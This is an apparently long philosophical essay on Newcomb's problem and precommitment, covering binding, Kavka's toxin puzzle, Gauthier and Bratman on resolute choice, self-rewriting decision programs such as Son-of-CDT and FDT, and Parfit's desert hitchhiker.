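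Resolve works differently, because it leaves the payoffs alone. The extra $1,000 is still available on Tuesday, and she has to leave it because of what she decided on Sunday. Whether anyone can do this without outside help is a separate question. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes a pure case, which he calls binding, after earlier writers. A person who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deliberating. Schwarz thinks it uncontroversial that someone who can do this before the prediction should do so. But he denies that she later decides to one-box, rationally or otherwise, because by then she isn't deciding anything.

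The advantage of resolve is that it may be free, and its drawback is that other people can't always see it. Yudkowsky discusses a game from the philosopher Edward McClennen that brings this out. Row moves first and Column moves second. With plainer names for the moves, the payoffs to Row and Column are:

| | Column honours | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row is guarded | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

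Column does better by exploiting, whether Row trusts it or is guarded. Row can see this, so it is guarded and each gets 2. If Column paid 0.2 for a device that forced it to honour, Row would trust it and Column would end up with 2.8. If Column only made a silent resolution to honour, Row might not know about it and stay guarded, which would leave Column with 1, its worst result. A predictor with a brain scanner can detect a silent resolution, but one who reads contracts and bank statements needs a written record.

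The earlier writers whom Schwarz follows are Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, who argue that the power to bind oneself can save perfectly rational people from certain losses. In one of their puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he comes out of Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, before he has collected anything. Each new offer is as good as the last, and he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell. If he could bind himself to stop after a thousand deals, he would spend 1,000 days in Hell and then 2,000 in Heaven. (A thousand and one would be better still, so there is no best place to stop, but almost any is better than none.)

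Arntzenius and his co-authors hold that people face decisions one at a time, and that someone who makes each one rationally has done nothing wrong by the standards of decision theory. So they don't accuse the man of an overall irrationality that shows up only in the whole series of choices. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reads them as defending the general principle that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves, the disaster doesn't count against the rule. He argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates, and that we should reject it.

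Newcomb's problem is a good test of that principle. The principle would excuse a causal decision theorist who walks in uncommitted and leaves with $1,000, since her theory would have recommended committing if she had been able to do so in time. This is reasonable if she had no outside means of committing, such as an escrow agent. It is less comfortable if she lacked only resolve, because an inability to stick to a plan one knows to be good seems to be a shortcoming in the agent, and one that a theory of rational choice might address. According to Schwarz, Arntzenius and his co-authors themselves conclude that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. Schwarz has some sympathy with the idea.

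### Committing with no notice

So far the woman has known that a predictor was coming. In the usual version of the problem, the chooser gets no warning, which suggests that people should commit to one-boxing now, in case they ever face a predictor. Schwarz reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses this advice.

The rule also has to include *q*, the chance that she will ever meet such a predictor. Suppose she pays *k* today whether she meets one or not. She should then commit if *q* × [(*a* − *b*) × $1,000,000 − $1,000] is greater than *k*. With the lawyer's fee and the predictor from the earlier example, the threshold for *q* is a little over 1%, and John Q's guess of 1 in 10 is well above it. Most people would put the chance far lower. At one in a million, the commitment is worth about 50 cents, which would still justify a resolution that took no effort and did no harm.

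Schwarz objects that committing might do harm. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to predict what the chooser would do in the *original* problem. She puts the million in the opaque box if she thinks the chooser would two-box there, and leaves it empty if she thinks the chooser would one-box. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and a commitment to one-box in Newcomb's problem doesn't forbid it. But the committed one-boxer has lost the million by being committed. If the demon is as accurate as the predictor above, committing lowers the chooser's average takings from $801,000 to $301,000.

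If *r* is the chance of meeting the demon, then with these figures a commitment made today is worth $499,000*q* − $500,000*r* − *k*. If the demon is as likely to turn up as the predictor, even a free commitment loses money. Schwarz says neither is more far-fetched than the other, and without more information about the world nobody can say whether it pays to be a one-boxer.

A reader of Schwarz's post replied that situations like Newcomb's problem occur all the time, because people decide whether to trust one another by judging character, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that the first claim may depend on treating people as if they cared only about money, when they also care about the person they are dealing with and about their own integrity. His answer casts some doubt on how common true Newcomb problems are, but it doesn't show that such demons are any more common. If people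 reward trustworthiness more often than they punish it, that is a reason to be trustworthy towards people, but it is much weaker evidence about what an unknown machine with two boxes would reward.

If an agent will hear about the predictor before it collects its information, she loses nothing by waiting until then to commit, and she will know more about what kind of predictor it is. Committing today helps only if the predictor collects its information before she hears of it, and in those cases she has the least idea what it will be looking for.

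### Submitting a program

A person who wants to become a one-boxer may be unable to change, or the change may not last. She avoids this problem if she writes a computer program to play for her. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* builds a series of games on this idea.

An entrant writes a program that will choose one box or two. A human programmer, who never makes a mistake, reads the code, puts the million in the opaque box if the program will one-box, and then runs the program. The entrant keeps the money. Both camps agree that she should submit a program that one-boxes. This follows easily from CDT, because what she submits determines what the programmer reads. So *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

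The next game has many rounds. In some, the programmer fills the boxes after reading the code, and in others the amounts are random. The program receives an input indicating which kind of round it is in. Both camps would again submit the same program, which takes one box when the programmer's prediction determined the contents and both boxes when it didn't. The essay calls this input "RetroCausality", which is misleading because the entrant writes the code before anyone reads it and the game involves no backward causation.

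In the last game the organisers' computers have a virus, so the entrant has to press the buttons her program would have pressed on a keypad herself. The programmer checks her against the code, and she has to start again if she departs from it. One-boxers and two-boxers would both press the buttons the code specifies. The essay concludes that the original problem with a perfect predictor works the same way, in that the player makes the real decision before the scan and only carries it out when picking up the boxes.

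But that last game depends on the checking. An entrant who presses the wrong button gains nothing, so the organisers have bound her from outside, as the escrow agent did. If they filled the boxes from her code, left the room and let her press either button, the old dispute would return. Two-boxers would submit the one-boxing program and then press the button for both boxes. The essay's reply would be that a perfect predictor examines her whole brain and not just the code, so it would have found that plan. This is true, but she is then submitting herself, and she can't rewrite herself as easily as a program. The essay acknowledges this and advises readers to try to convince themselves to one-box, but not to be surprised if people two-box anyway, since we can't edit our own source code.

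### A program that rewrites itself

Some programs could edit their own dispositions. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky considers an agent that runs causal or evidential decision theory and can replace its own way of making decisions. He argues that if the agent has to choose between staying as it is and imitating his timeless theory, it will imitate the timeless theory on a large class of problems. That theory was the forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT).

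For CDT, he uses the argument about the irrevocable resolution. He needs a different example for EDT, because an evidential agent already one-boxes. In Newcomb's Soda, each volunteer in a trial drinks one of two sodas, picked at random, and then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The Chocolate Soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it will get $1,000,000 at the end of the trial. The Vanilla Soda creates an unconscious desire for vanilla ice cream and comes with no payment. Anyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets an extra $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

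After drinking, an evidential agent will pick chocolate, because picking it is evidence that the agent drank the soda that goes with the million. It calculates an expected value of $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla. Before drinking, though, committing to either flavour is no evidence about which soda it will get. The chance of the million is 50% either way, so committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 and to chocolate $500,000. By its own standards, the agent should commit to vanilla in advance.

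Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how much timing matters to a CDT agent, using a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the agent can edit its own code. Before it is copied, the agent will make itself a cooperator, because its copy will inherit the change. If it misses that chance and each of the two can rewrite itself afterwards, neither has a reason under CDT to do so, and both defect. The agent has the same goals before and after the copying, and is equally certain that the other player will do what it does.

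### Son-of-CDT

Yudkowsky's agent chooses between two ways of deciding. If an agent could write any program at all, CDT would not recommend the timeless theory. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it would instead recommend a program that, from the moment of the rewrite on, acts in whatever way would have had the best causal consequences as seen from that moment. This program is usually called Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that the program one-boxes if the predictor examined it after the rewrite, but two-boxes if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and worked out from that what the new program would do.

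Take a CDT program that rewrites itself on Wednesday and will play two games on Friday. The predictor in one game scanned its code on Tuesday, and was able to take the coming rewrite into account. The predictor in the other will scan it on Thursday. Each is right 90% of the time about what the program will do on Friday. On Wednesday the program can't affect Tuesday's scan, so CDT gives the million in that game a fixed probability, *p*. The options look like this:

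| What the program becomes | Value of the game with Tuesday's predictor | Value of the game with Thursday's predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, takes both boxes | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000*p* | $900,000 |
| Takes one box only if the scan came after the rewrite | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $900,000 |

CDT recommends Son-of-CDT, the last row. Always taking one box is $1,000 worse, because it leaves behind a visible box that CDT counts as free money, but it is $798,000 better than making no change. So Yudkowsky can be right that a CDT agent would choose to imitate his theory if the only alternative were not to change, while Soares and Fallenstein are right that the agent would prefer something else if that were available.

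The last row looks worse once the boxes are open. Tuesday's predictor has probably foreseen the exception and left its box empty, so Son-of-CDT will average $101,000 in that game and $1,001,000 over both. A program built to one-box from the start would average $1,800,000. The CDT program can calculate all this on Wednesday, but CDT gives it no reason to act differently.

Arbital notes that if a Son-of-CDT program goes on to write other programs, they will all check whether the predictor's knowledge came from before or after the moment when the first CDT agent wrote its successor. That moment matters only because the agent happened to follow CDT until then, not because of anything about the predictor's skill or honesty.

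Soares and Fallenstein use a case they call Retro Blackmail to argue that old predictions are not rare enough to ignore. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy program's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the program has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will always refuse. If the original code would lead the program to take this chance, the researcher could work that out and would not release the virus.

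CDT advises the program against accepting the rewrite. The researcher bases his prediction on the old code, which the rewrite cannot affect, so committing to refuse could only turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. The researcher works this out too, releases the virus and collects the money. Soares and Fallenstein add that, on one way of drawing the causal graph, a program expecting this blackmail would pay $49 million to stop somebody from making it refuse. Offering the program the rewrite before the theft would not have helped either, as long as the researcher bases his prediction on the original code.

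The case is far-fetched, but a predictor could realistically have early information about a program, since its designers may keep every version they wrote. People can also be judged on their past. Suppose a man with a bad record of broken promises resolves at thirty to keep his word. If he changed as Son-of-CDT does, he would be reliable with people who formed their opinion of him after he turned thirty. But whenever it benefited him, he would still break his word to people who judged him by what he was like at twenty, even if they had correctly predicted how he would turn out.

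FDT avoids the problem by not giving any date this role. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an agent called Fiona who receives a blackmail letter from someone who rarely misjudges who will pay. She refuses to pay, even though she is holding the letter and knows that he has misjudged her. She also wouldn't want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay. If she imagines her decision procedure making that switch, she must imagine it doing so wherever a blackmailer predicts it, which would attract more letters. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in fair problems, meaning that an agent who follows it would not choose to replace it. By "fair" they mean, roughly, problems that reward agents for what they choose and not for how they choose it. An agent who follows FDT does badly in Newcomb's Revenge, and Schwarz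 doesn't see why that problem should count as less fair than Newcomb's problem, since both pay people for a disposition.

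## Whether a disposition can be adopted at will

On Sunday, the woman who expects a predictor has good reason to want to be a one-boxer by Monday. It is less clear whether she can become one just by deciding to. She knows that by Tuesday the million will either be in the box or not, and that she can take an extra $1,000 either way. If she already expects to have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, it is hard to see how she could sincerely resolve to leave it.

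### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will check her intention at midnight. If she passes, she will have the money hours before the time for drinking, and she will then be free to change her mind.

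The million is harder to win than it first looks, because she can't intend to drink the toxin while planning to pour it away after collecting the money. If that is her plan at midnight, she plans not to drink, so at most she intends to form the intention to drink.

Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she commit herself to drinking. She could promise someone who would never release her that she will drink, sign a contract giving everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't, or hire a hitman to kill her if she backs out. Her daughter, a lawyer, points out that the billionaire's terms forbid all such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. A promise to herself would help only if she were one of those unusual people who never release themselves from such promises.

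The argument that she can't win the money goes like this:

1. To intend an act is to be disposed to do it because of something one values in the act or its possible consequences.
2. When the time comes to drink, the money will already be in her account or it won't, and drinking can't change that.
3. So she will have no reason to drink, and a day of pain is a good reason not to.
4. She knows all this at midnight.
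5. So at midnight she can't intend to drink.

The million dollars is a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but not a reason to drink it. Kavka thinks intentions are like beliefs, in that a person's reasons for acting constrain what she can intend, just as her evidence constrains what she can believe. If intending were an inner performance, like saying a sentence in one's head, she could do it at midnight even without a reason to drink.

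He hedges a little, saying that she can't form the intention or would find it extremely difficult. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* separates two readings of this claim. The constraint might be metaphysical, so that no state of mind she could be in would count as the intention. Or it might be rational, so that she could have the intention but couldn't form it rationally. On the second reading, someone slightly irrational could win the million dollars, because the scanner checks only whether the intention is there.

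### From the vial to the boxes

The same argument seems to apply to the woman who faces the boxes. The million gives her a reason to be a one-boxer, but not a reason to one-box on Tuesday, when leaving the $1,000 won't put anything in the opaque box. If she knows on Sunday that she will see things this way, she can't sincerely intend to leave the $1,000.

The billionaire, however, forbids tricks, whereas nobody in Newcomb's problem forbids the chooser to hire a hypnotist or an escrow agent. If she can't use outside help, it is because she lacks the time or money, or didn't know a predictor was coming.

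The woman with the boxes also has evidence that the person with the vial lacks. Kavka's chooser remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to find that earlier winners had drunk the toxin. The chooser's nephew, a private investigator, reports that nobody has received the offer before or, in an alternative version, that past winners drank less often than past losers. The woman with the boxes has the kind of record the nephew failed to find. If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she thinks this record gives her a reason to one-box, and she can intend to do it as easily as she can intend to go shopping.

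But then she is already a one-boxer and doesn't need to adopt the disposition. The argument works best against someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and expects to follow it on Tuesday, but that is also the person who most needs the advice to become a one-boxer.

Finally, the billionaire pays for the intention and doesn't care what she does afterwards, while the predictor tries to forecast what she will do. A sincere intention that she is likely to abandon would satisfy the billionaire but might not lead the predictor to forecast one-boxing.

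### Deciding and training

The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi explains why some attitudes are hard to produce on demand. Believing that it will rain means having settled whether it will rain, and intending to drink the toxin means having settled whether to drink it. A person controls such attitudes by settling the relevant question, so the only reasons that work directly are ones she takes to bear on that question. A bribe can't directly make her believe it will rain, for example, because it has no bearing on whether it will.

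People can also manage their attitudes indirectly, by doing things they expect to change those attitudes. Hieronymi calls this managerial control. Someone who wants to stop fearing dogs can spend time with a friendly one, and she can do this for any reason, including a bribe.

A person might adopt a disposition directly or indirectly. In direct adoption, she decides to act in a certain way and is thereby disposed to do so. In indirect adoption, she does something else, such as practising or moving to a new town, because she expects it to give her the disposition in time. The toxin argument rules out one form of direct adoption, in which she makes the decision to get a reward for having the disposition.

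| What she does before the scan | Kind of adoption | Does the toxin argument rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves to one-box because one-boxers get rich | Direct | Yes, if she expects to see no reason to leave the $1,000 |
| Thinks the problem through and concludes that one-boxing is right | Direct | No |
| Practises keeping resolutions until she no longer reopens them | Indirect | No |
| Spends her time with people who despise going back on a plan | Indirect | No |
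| Comes to care about keeping her word to herself | Indirect | No |

The second row matters because many people haven't made up their minds about Newcomb's problem. Someone who is wavering can become a one-boxer by being persuaded, perhaps in an afternoon. But she can't find the arguments for one-boxing convincing just because it would pay her to. Someone who has thought hard about the problem and remains a two-boxer can't become a one-boxer this way unless she hears a new argument.

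Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives some support to the third row. It stresses that people often stick to an intention without deliberating about whether to do so, out of habits that govern when they reconsider. A woman could train herself in such habits, starting with small things like leaving a party at the time she had planned, and might eventually become someone who simply carries out what she decided on Sunday.

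Still, habits of this kind are least reliable when something prompts people to think about what they are doing. On Tuesday somebody will put $1,000 in front of her and ask her what she wants to do, so a habit that works for parties may not work then.

A change in values would be more reliable. Suppose she comes to dislike breaking a resolution so much that she would pay $2,000 to avoid it. Then on Tuesday she has an ordinary reason to leave the $1,000, and under CDT she should leave it. Her dislike changes the payoff of the later act, as the escrow agent did. The toxin argument doesn't apply, because its third step is false of her. But she has only until tomorrow's scan, and values like this usually take years to acquire.

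Indirect adoption is coherent but slow, so the advice to "choose to be a one-boxer" may be reasonable for someone who has a few years to change, but impossible to follow for someone who thinks two-boxing is right and has only a few days.

### Whether she would have a reason after all

Several philosophers think direct adoption is possible too, because they think the person with the vial would have a reason to drink. David Gauthier gives the most detailed defence of this view.

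*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) begins with a story, adapted from David Hume, about two farmers. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the second's a week later. Each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. The second farmer will help with the earlier harvest, but only if he expects the first to help him in return. He is a good judge of sincerity, and the first farmer is a poor liar. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, where no one will know his reputation.

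If the first farmer judges each act by its consequences from that moment on, he'll see that once his own crops are in, helping would take work and bring him no benefit. He therefore can't sincerely say that he will help, and both men harvest alone. Gauthier agrees with Kavka at least that a person can't sincerely commit himself to something he believes he'll have sufficient reason not to do.

He concludes that the farmer is deliberating in the wrong way. We should judge a way of deliberating by how well a person's life goes if he uses it, including the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to. A farmer who is prepared to return the favour can make a deal that a farmer who isn't prepared to return it can't.

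This would be absurd if it required people to keep every commitment, so Gauthier proposes a test. It is rational to carry out a commitment if one expects to be better off by doing so than if one had made no commitment. A man who promises to meet someone, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break his promise if doing so causes only a minor inconvenience. But a man who offers $100 for something he values at $100, and later realises that the seller would have accepted $50, should still pay. He could have made a better offer, but he is no worse off than if he had made none. Most threats fail the test, because someone who carries out a threat that didn't work is worse off than if she had never made it.

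Drinking the toxin easily passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. Gauthier answers the objection that it is mad to make oneself ill for nothing by imagining a couch with straps, a tube and a time lock that would force the toxin down one's throat at eight in the morning. If the donor accepted being strapped in as proof of intention, he argues, a sensible person would put up with the uncomfortable night. Making up one's mind to drink would achieve the same thing without the straps, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

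One-boxing also passes the test. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, a woman who commits to one-boxing and follows through can expect $900,000, compared with $101,000 if she had stayed uncommitted. If she saw on Tuesday that the opaque box was empty, she would no longer be bound by the commitment under this test, because leaving with nothing is worse than any outcome she could have had as a two-boxer.

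In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects Gauthier's argument and another that treats an intention as a promise to oneself. The transfer principle concerns whether the rationality of adopting a disposition passes to the acts that express it. But whether the woman can adopt the disposition depends much more on whether she believes Gauthier than on whether he is right. If she believes him, she expects to have a reason to leave the $1,000, so she can sincerely intend to leave it even if her belief is false.

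Gauthier considers a similar objection, that it would be irrational to return the other farmer's help but rational to convince oneself otherwise. He replies that a theory of rationality that people must trick themselves into abandoning is worse than one that doesn't defeat itself. He may be right, but a two-boxer who finds Gauthier's theory unconvincing can't adopt it just to get a million dollars. She would be trying to believe something for a reward, which Kavka thinks is no easier than intending something for one. She might be able to acquire the belief indirectly, as Pascal advised unbelievers to do, but that takes time too.

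### Resolve and regret

Edward McClennen calls his view resolute choice and contrasts it with sophisticated choice. A sophisticated chooser works out on Sunday what she would do on Tuesday, rejects any plan she wouldn't carry out, and picks the best of the rest. If she has no outside help and expects to take both boxes, she rejects the plan to one-box and is left with an expected $101,000. A resolute chooser picks the plan that is best as judged on Sunday, and on Tuesday she treats the matter as settled.

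In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) groups resolute choice with Gauthier's view. Both accept that a rational agent tries to do as well as possible, but deny that she should always judge by what is best at the moment of acting. Greene quotes McClennen, who describes his own book as a brief for "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) object that a strongly resolute person is too much like a machine locked into its plan. This seems a little unfair. That description fits Schwarz's self-binder, who turns herself into an automaton, but McClennen's chooser can still take the second box. She leaves it because she has made up her mind, and because she is glad, on Tuesday as well as on Sunday, to be someone who sticks to her plans.

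A more serious problem is that understanding resolute choice doesn't make someone capable of it. Some people can make a decision and not reopen it. Someone who can't do this won't gain the ability by resolving to have it, because she is as likely to abandon that resolution as any other. She has to develop the ability through practice.

Bratman looks for a position between sophistication and resolution. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he starts from two reasons why people plan. They have limited time and attention, so they can't work everything out afresh at each moment, and they need to predict what they will do in order to coordinate with others and with themselves. Plans don't help with either if people drop them too easily. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman thinks that resolution is too restrictive, because it doesn't let people alter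 a choice when their ranking of the options changes, and that sophistication can't explain why people should sometimes stick to an intention despite such a change.

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, gives the example of a person who likes to work after dinner. Two glasses of wine would spoil the evening's work, so she has a policy of drinking one. During dinner, she really does prefer to have a second glass just this once. Bratman thinks a preference like this would normally override an earlier policy, and that ignoring it would be what he calls "policy worship". But she knows she would later regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. Since she identifies with her future point of view, this can make it rational for her to refuse.

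According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, the no-regret condition makes it rational to stick with a resolution only if, at the end of the plan, one would be glad to have stuck with it and would regret having failed to. Drinking the toxin doesn't meet this condition. Someone offered the money will spend a day in pain and wish she hadn't drunk it if she does, but if she pours it away, she'll have the money and her health, and nothing to regret. So Bratman agrees with Kavka that drinking would be irrational, and a person who knows this can't rationally form the intention to drink. Gauthier acknowledges that he and Bratman disagree about this.

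The wine drinker wants a second glass only temporarily. She prefers one glass to two before dinner, and does so again afterwards. The woman with the boxes never stops wanting the extra $1,000. If she takes one box and finds it full, she'll be very glad that she was a one-boxer on Monday. But if she thinks like a causal decision theorist, she'll also believe that she could have had another $1,000, so she won't be glad that she took only one box on Tuesday.

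If she believes instead that the box would have been empty had she taken both, she will be glad she took only one and will meet the condition. Bratman's test doesn't establish which belief is correct, so anyone who uses it to defend one-boxing must also show that the second belief is right.

### The golf swing

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) try to do that in *The philosopher's paradox*, starting with an example from golf. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, the part of the swing after the club hits the ball. The ball is already in the air by then, so the follow-through can't affect its flight. It matters because a swing is one continuous movement, and a golfer can't make the first part properly unless she is on track to complete the whole swing.

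They then imagine a golfer with a strained shoulder who wants to avoid the painful second half of her swing. She reasons that once she has made contact, she has either hit the ball well or she hasn't, and in both cases she may as well stop. So she plans to swing hard and then go limp. She hits one bad shot after another, and wonders how she went wrong by following decision theory.

Viger and his co-authors say that a decision, like a swing, extends over time. It starts no later than the interview with the predictor and ends when the player takes her boxes. Her rationality holds it together, because a rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions mostly cohere with one another over time. Her psychological make-up causes her choice and, through the predictor, causes the million to be there. If she isn't going to take just one box, she won't strike the predictor as a one-boxer beforehand.

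This is persuasive as an account of what it takes to adopt a disposition. The injured golfer can't get a good shot by planning only half a swing. Similarly, the woman can't get a one-boxer's brain scan without planning to take only one box on Tuesday, because sincerely resolving on Sunday to one-box includes that plan.

It is less persuasive about what she should do on Tuesday. Suppose a golfer swings properly, intending to follow through, but a shout makes her stop just after she hits the ball. The ball will fly just as well. The follow-through is only evidence of how she swung before hitting the ball, and two-boxers say the same kind of thing about one-boxing.

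Viger and colleagues reply that if the woman who won a million had taken both boxes, she would have won $1,000, not $1,001,000. For her to choose differently, they think, her earlier psychology would have had to be different, and the predictor would have noticed. This is a backtracking counterfactual, a claim that if the present were different, the past would have been different too. David Lewis held that when we ask what would have happened, we normally keep the past fixed and imagine a tiny miracle just before the choice. Here, the miracle would turn a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last instant. Viger and colleagues object that her choice would then clash with her own history and so be irrational, and that the predictor would be wrong, contrary to its record.

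Neither objection is decisive. A predictor that is right 99% of the time could be wrong this time. Nor is every late change of mind incoherent. Someone who acts on a good argument she has just heard may be more rational than someone who ignores it for the sake of continuity. A lifelong two-boxer who takes both boxes is also acting coherently, and she will leave with $1,000. The golf analogy therefore supports adopting the right disposition early and sincerely, but it offers a lifelong two-boxer no way to start over after the interview.

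### Planning to take both boxes anyway

The most tempting plan is still to become a one-boxer and then take both boxes, which would be worth $1,001,000 if it worked. There are several ways to try it, and some are more likely to work than others.

Suppose someone plans to become a one-boxer before the predictor scans her and then take both boxes. If she has the whole plan in mind during the scan, she isn't a one-boxer, because she intends to take both boxes. A reliable person may oversleep once, but she doesn't plan to. Similarly, someone who plans to depart from a disposition on the only occasion when it would matter doesn't have that disposition, and is at best good at appearing to have it.

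She might try to convince herself on Sunday and leave the rest for later. Viger and colleagues describe a "second-guessing-one-boxer" who persuades herself that she will take one box, then reasons at the last moment that she must have convinced the predictor too and can safely take both. They think this strategy would leave signs like any other, and that a predictor that has been right 99% of the time would detect them even if everybody used it. This seems right if she regularly talks herself out of things. A predictor that has examined thousands of people will have seen many who sincerely meant to take one box and later changed their minds, and it may have learned to distrust people who know the dominance argument too well.

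Or she might sincerely intend to one-box, with no thought of doing otherwise, and then change her mind for reasons that nothing in Monday's scan would have suggested. In that case she can get $1,001,000. But she can't plan on this, because as soon as she hopes for it on Sunday, the scan can detect that hope.

A less accurate predictor would leave room for an ordinary lie. Wapner (2024) models the billionaire's offer with a lie detector that makes mistakes, and reports that current estimates of the accuracy of such tests, for both true and false statements, are between 70% and 80%. Suppose a predictor used a detector that was right 75% of the time, asked each player whether she would take one box, and filled the box if she said yes and passed. Then:

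- A sincere one-boxer who follows through can expect 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000.
- A liar who takes both boxes can expect 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000.

Even with a detector this poor, sincerity is worth about half a million dollars more than lying. Lying is better only if the detector is barely better than chance, or if the player is a much better liar than most. A two-boxer who can't make herself sincere may still be better off lying, since admitting the truth would get her $1,000.

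### Choosing a character with a character

A deeper worry about choosing what kind of person to be is that a person's reasons for choosing a new character depend on the character she already has. If she didn't choose that one, it is unclear in what sense the new one is her choice. If she did, she must have relied on a still earlier character to choose it, and so on back to childhood.

The philosopher Galen Strawson uses a regress of this kind to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. People act as they do because of the way they are. To be ultimately responsible for their acts, they would have to be responsible for the way they are, at least in the mental respects that matter. They would therefore have to have chosen to be that way, based on principles and preferences they had also chosen, and nobody can complete such a series of choices. Strawson accepts that people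 can change themselves, but points out that how they try, and how far they succeed, depend on what they were like before.

Compatibilists, who believe that people can choose freely even if earlier causes determine what they choose, reply that a choice must start from some aims, but it doesn't matter where those aims came from. A woman who let a friend down at twenty and resolved to be reliable used the shame her parents had taught her to feel. The change was still her own doing, in the sense that she saw a reason for it and acted on it. In the case of the boxes, wanting money is enough of a starting aim, and hardly anyone has to choose to want it.

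This reply concedes that nobody creates herself from nothing, and Strawson's conclusion about ultimate responsibility may still hold. But the advice to become a one-boxer doesn't depend on ultimate responsibility, because the predictor fills the box if it finds that the woman is disposed to one-box, whether or not she deserves credit for that disposition.

The regress does show that an agent's ability to follow the advice depends on the dispositions it starts with. The CDT program that rewrote itself on Wednesday used CDT to choose its successor, so it became Son-of-CDT instead of a program that always one-boxes. Similarly, someone with a weak will and a strong attachment to the dominance argument will find it harder to become a one-boxer than someone who has always been stubborn.

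### Choosing what someone has already predicted

A more radical objection is that accurate prediction leaves nothing to choose. On this view, a person isn't free in what she does if a machine can forecast it however hard she tries to stop it. Asking what she should do would then be like asking what a circuit should output after someone has wired it. If she is free, she can outwit the predictor, so she should take both boxes. Otherwise, she is already either a one-boxer or a two-boxer, and can only hope that she is a one-boxer.

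This objection concerns predictions that would succeed even if the person predicted did her best to defeat them. It doesn't assume that every correct prediction destroys freedom. A husband who predicts that his wife will have coffee at breakfast hasn't taken away her choice, since she had no interest in proving him wrong.

But failing to defeat a prediction shows only that she can't be unpredictable to this particular observer. That limits her, but she can still take one box or both, depending on what she decides. She considers reasons, and they affect what she does. A compatibilist thinks choosing consists of this, and the predictor doesn't interfere with it. The predictor is right because it has good information about how she decides.

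Viger and colleagues similarly point out that someone with left-wing views will probably support a law requiring gun registration. Anyone who knows her could have predicted this, but nobody concludes that she didn't make up her own mind. Viger and colleagues accept that the usual description of Newcomb's problem conflicts with some libertarian theories of free will, on which a free decision must be completely independent of earlier events. On such a theory, the problem is incoherent unless the predictor is supernatural.

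The objection also undermines advice that many of its defenders give. They say that although the woman has nothing to choose on Tuesday, she would be wise to commit to one-boxing beforehand if she could. But a good enough predictor could also have forecast, last year, whether she would make a commitment this Sunday. If prediction leaves her no choice on Tuesday, it leaves her none on Sunday either, and advising her to commit is as pointless as advising her to take one box. If she can still choose on Sunday despite last year's forecast, she can also choose on Tuesday despite Monday's. The two days differ in whether her choice can still influence what the predictor puts in the box.

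## How other people predict and treat a known type

The predictors most people meet are other people. They guess what someone will do from her face, her record and the way she talks, and decide whether to lend her money or give her a job. They are much less accurate than a brain scanner, but there are many of them, and their help can be worth more than the money in a box.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver in the area stops. He has no money with him, but he promises her "a great reward" if she takes him home. He is a hopeless liar, and a blush or a change in his tone of voice gives him away.

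Say the reward is $100. Once he is home, he will have everything he wanted from the driver, so paying her will only make him $100 poorer. If he always does what is best for him from then on, he won't pay. He knows this in the desert, so he can't promise convincingly, and she leaves him there.

Greene states the assumptions the story needs. The traveller cares about getting home and keeping his money, but not about keeping promises. He can't bind himself in advance, and the driver can't punish him afterwards. Greene also assumes that the driver has a 90% chance of rescuing a man who would pay and a 10% chance of rescuing one who wouldn't. If a rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, a man who would pay can expect 0.9 × $999,900, or about $900,000, and one who wouldn't can expect $100,000.

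Greene points out that this is Newcomb's problem with the opaque box already open, since the traveller knows he is safe before he decides whether to pay. It resembles the version with two transparent boxes, where even evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends taking the extra money. A follower of EDT who couldn't commit himself to paying would be left in the desert, like a follower of causal decision theory (CDT).

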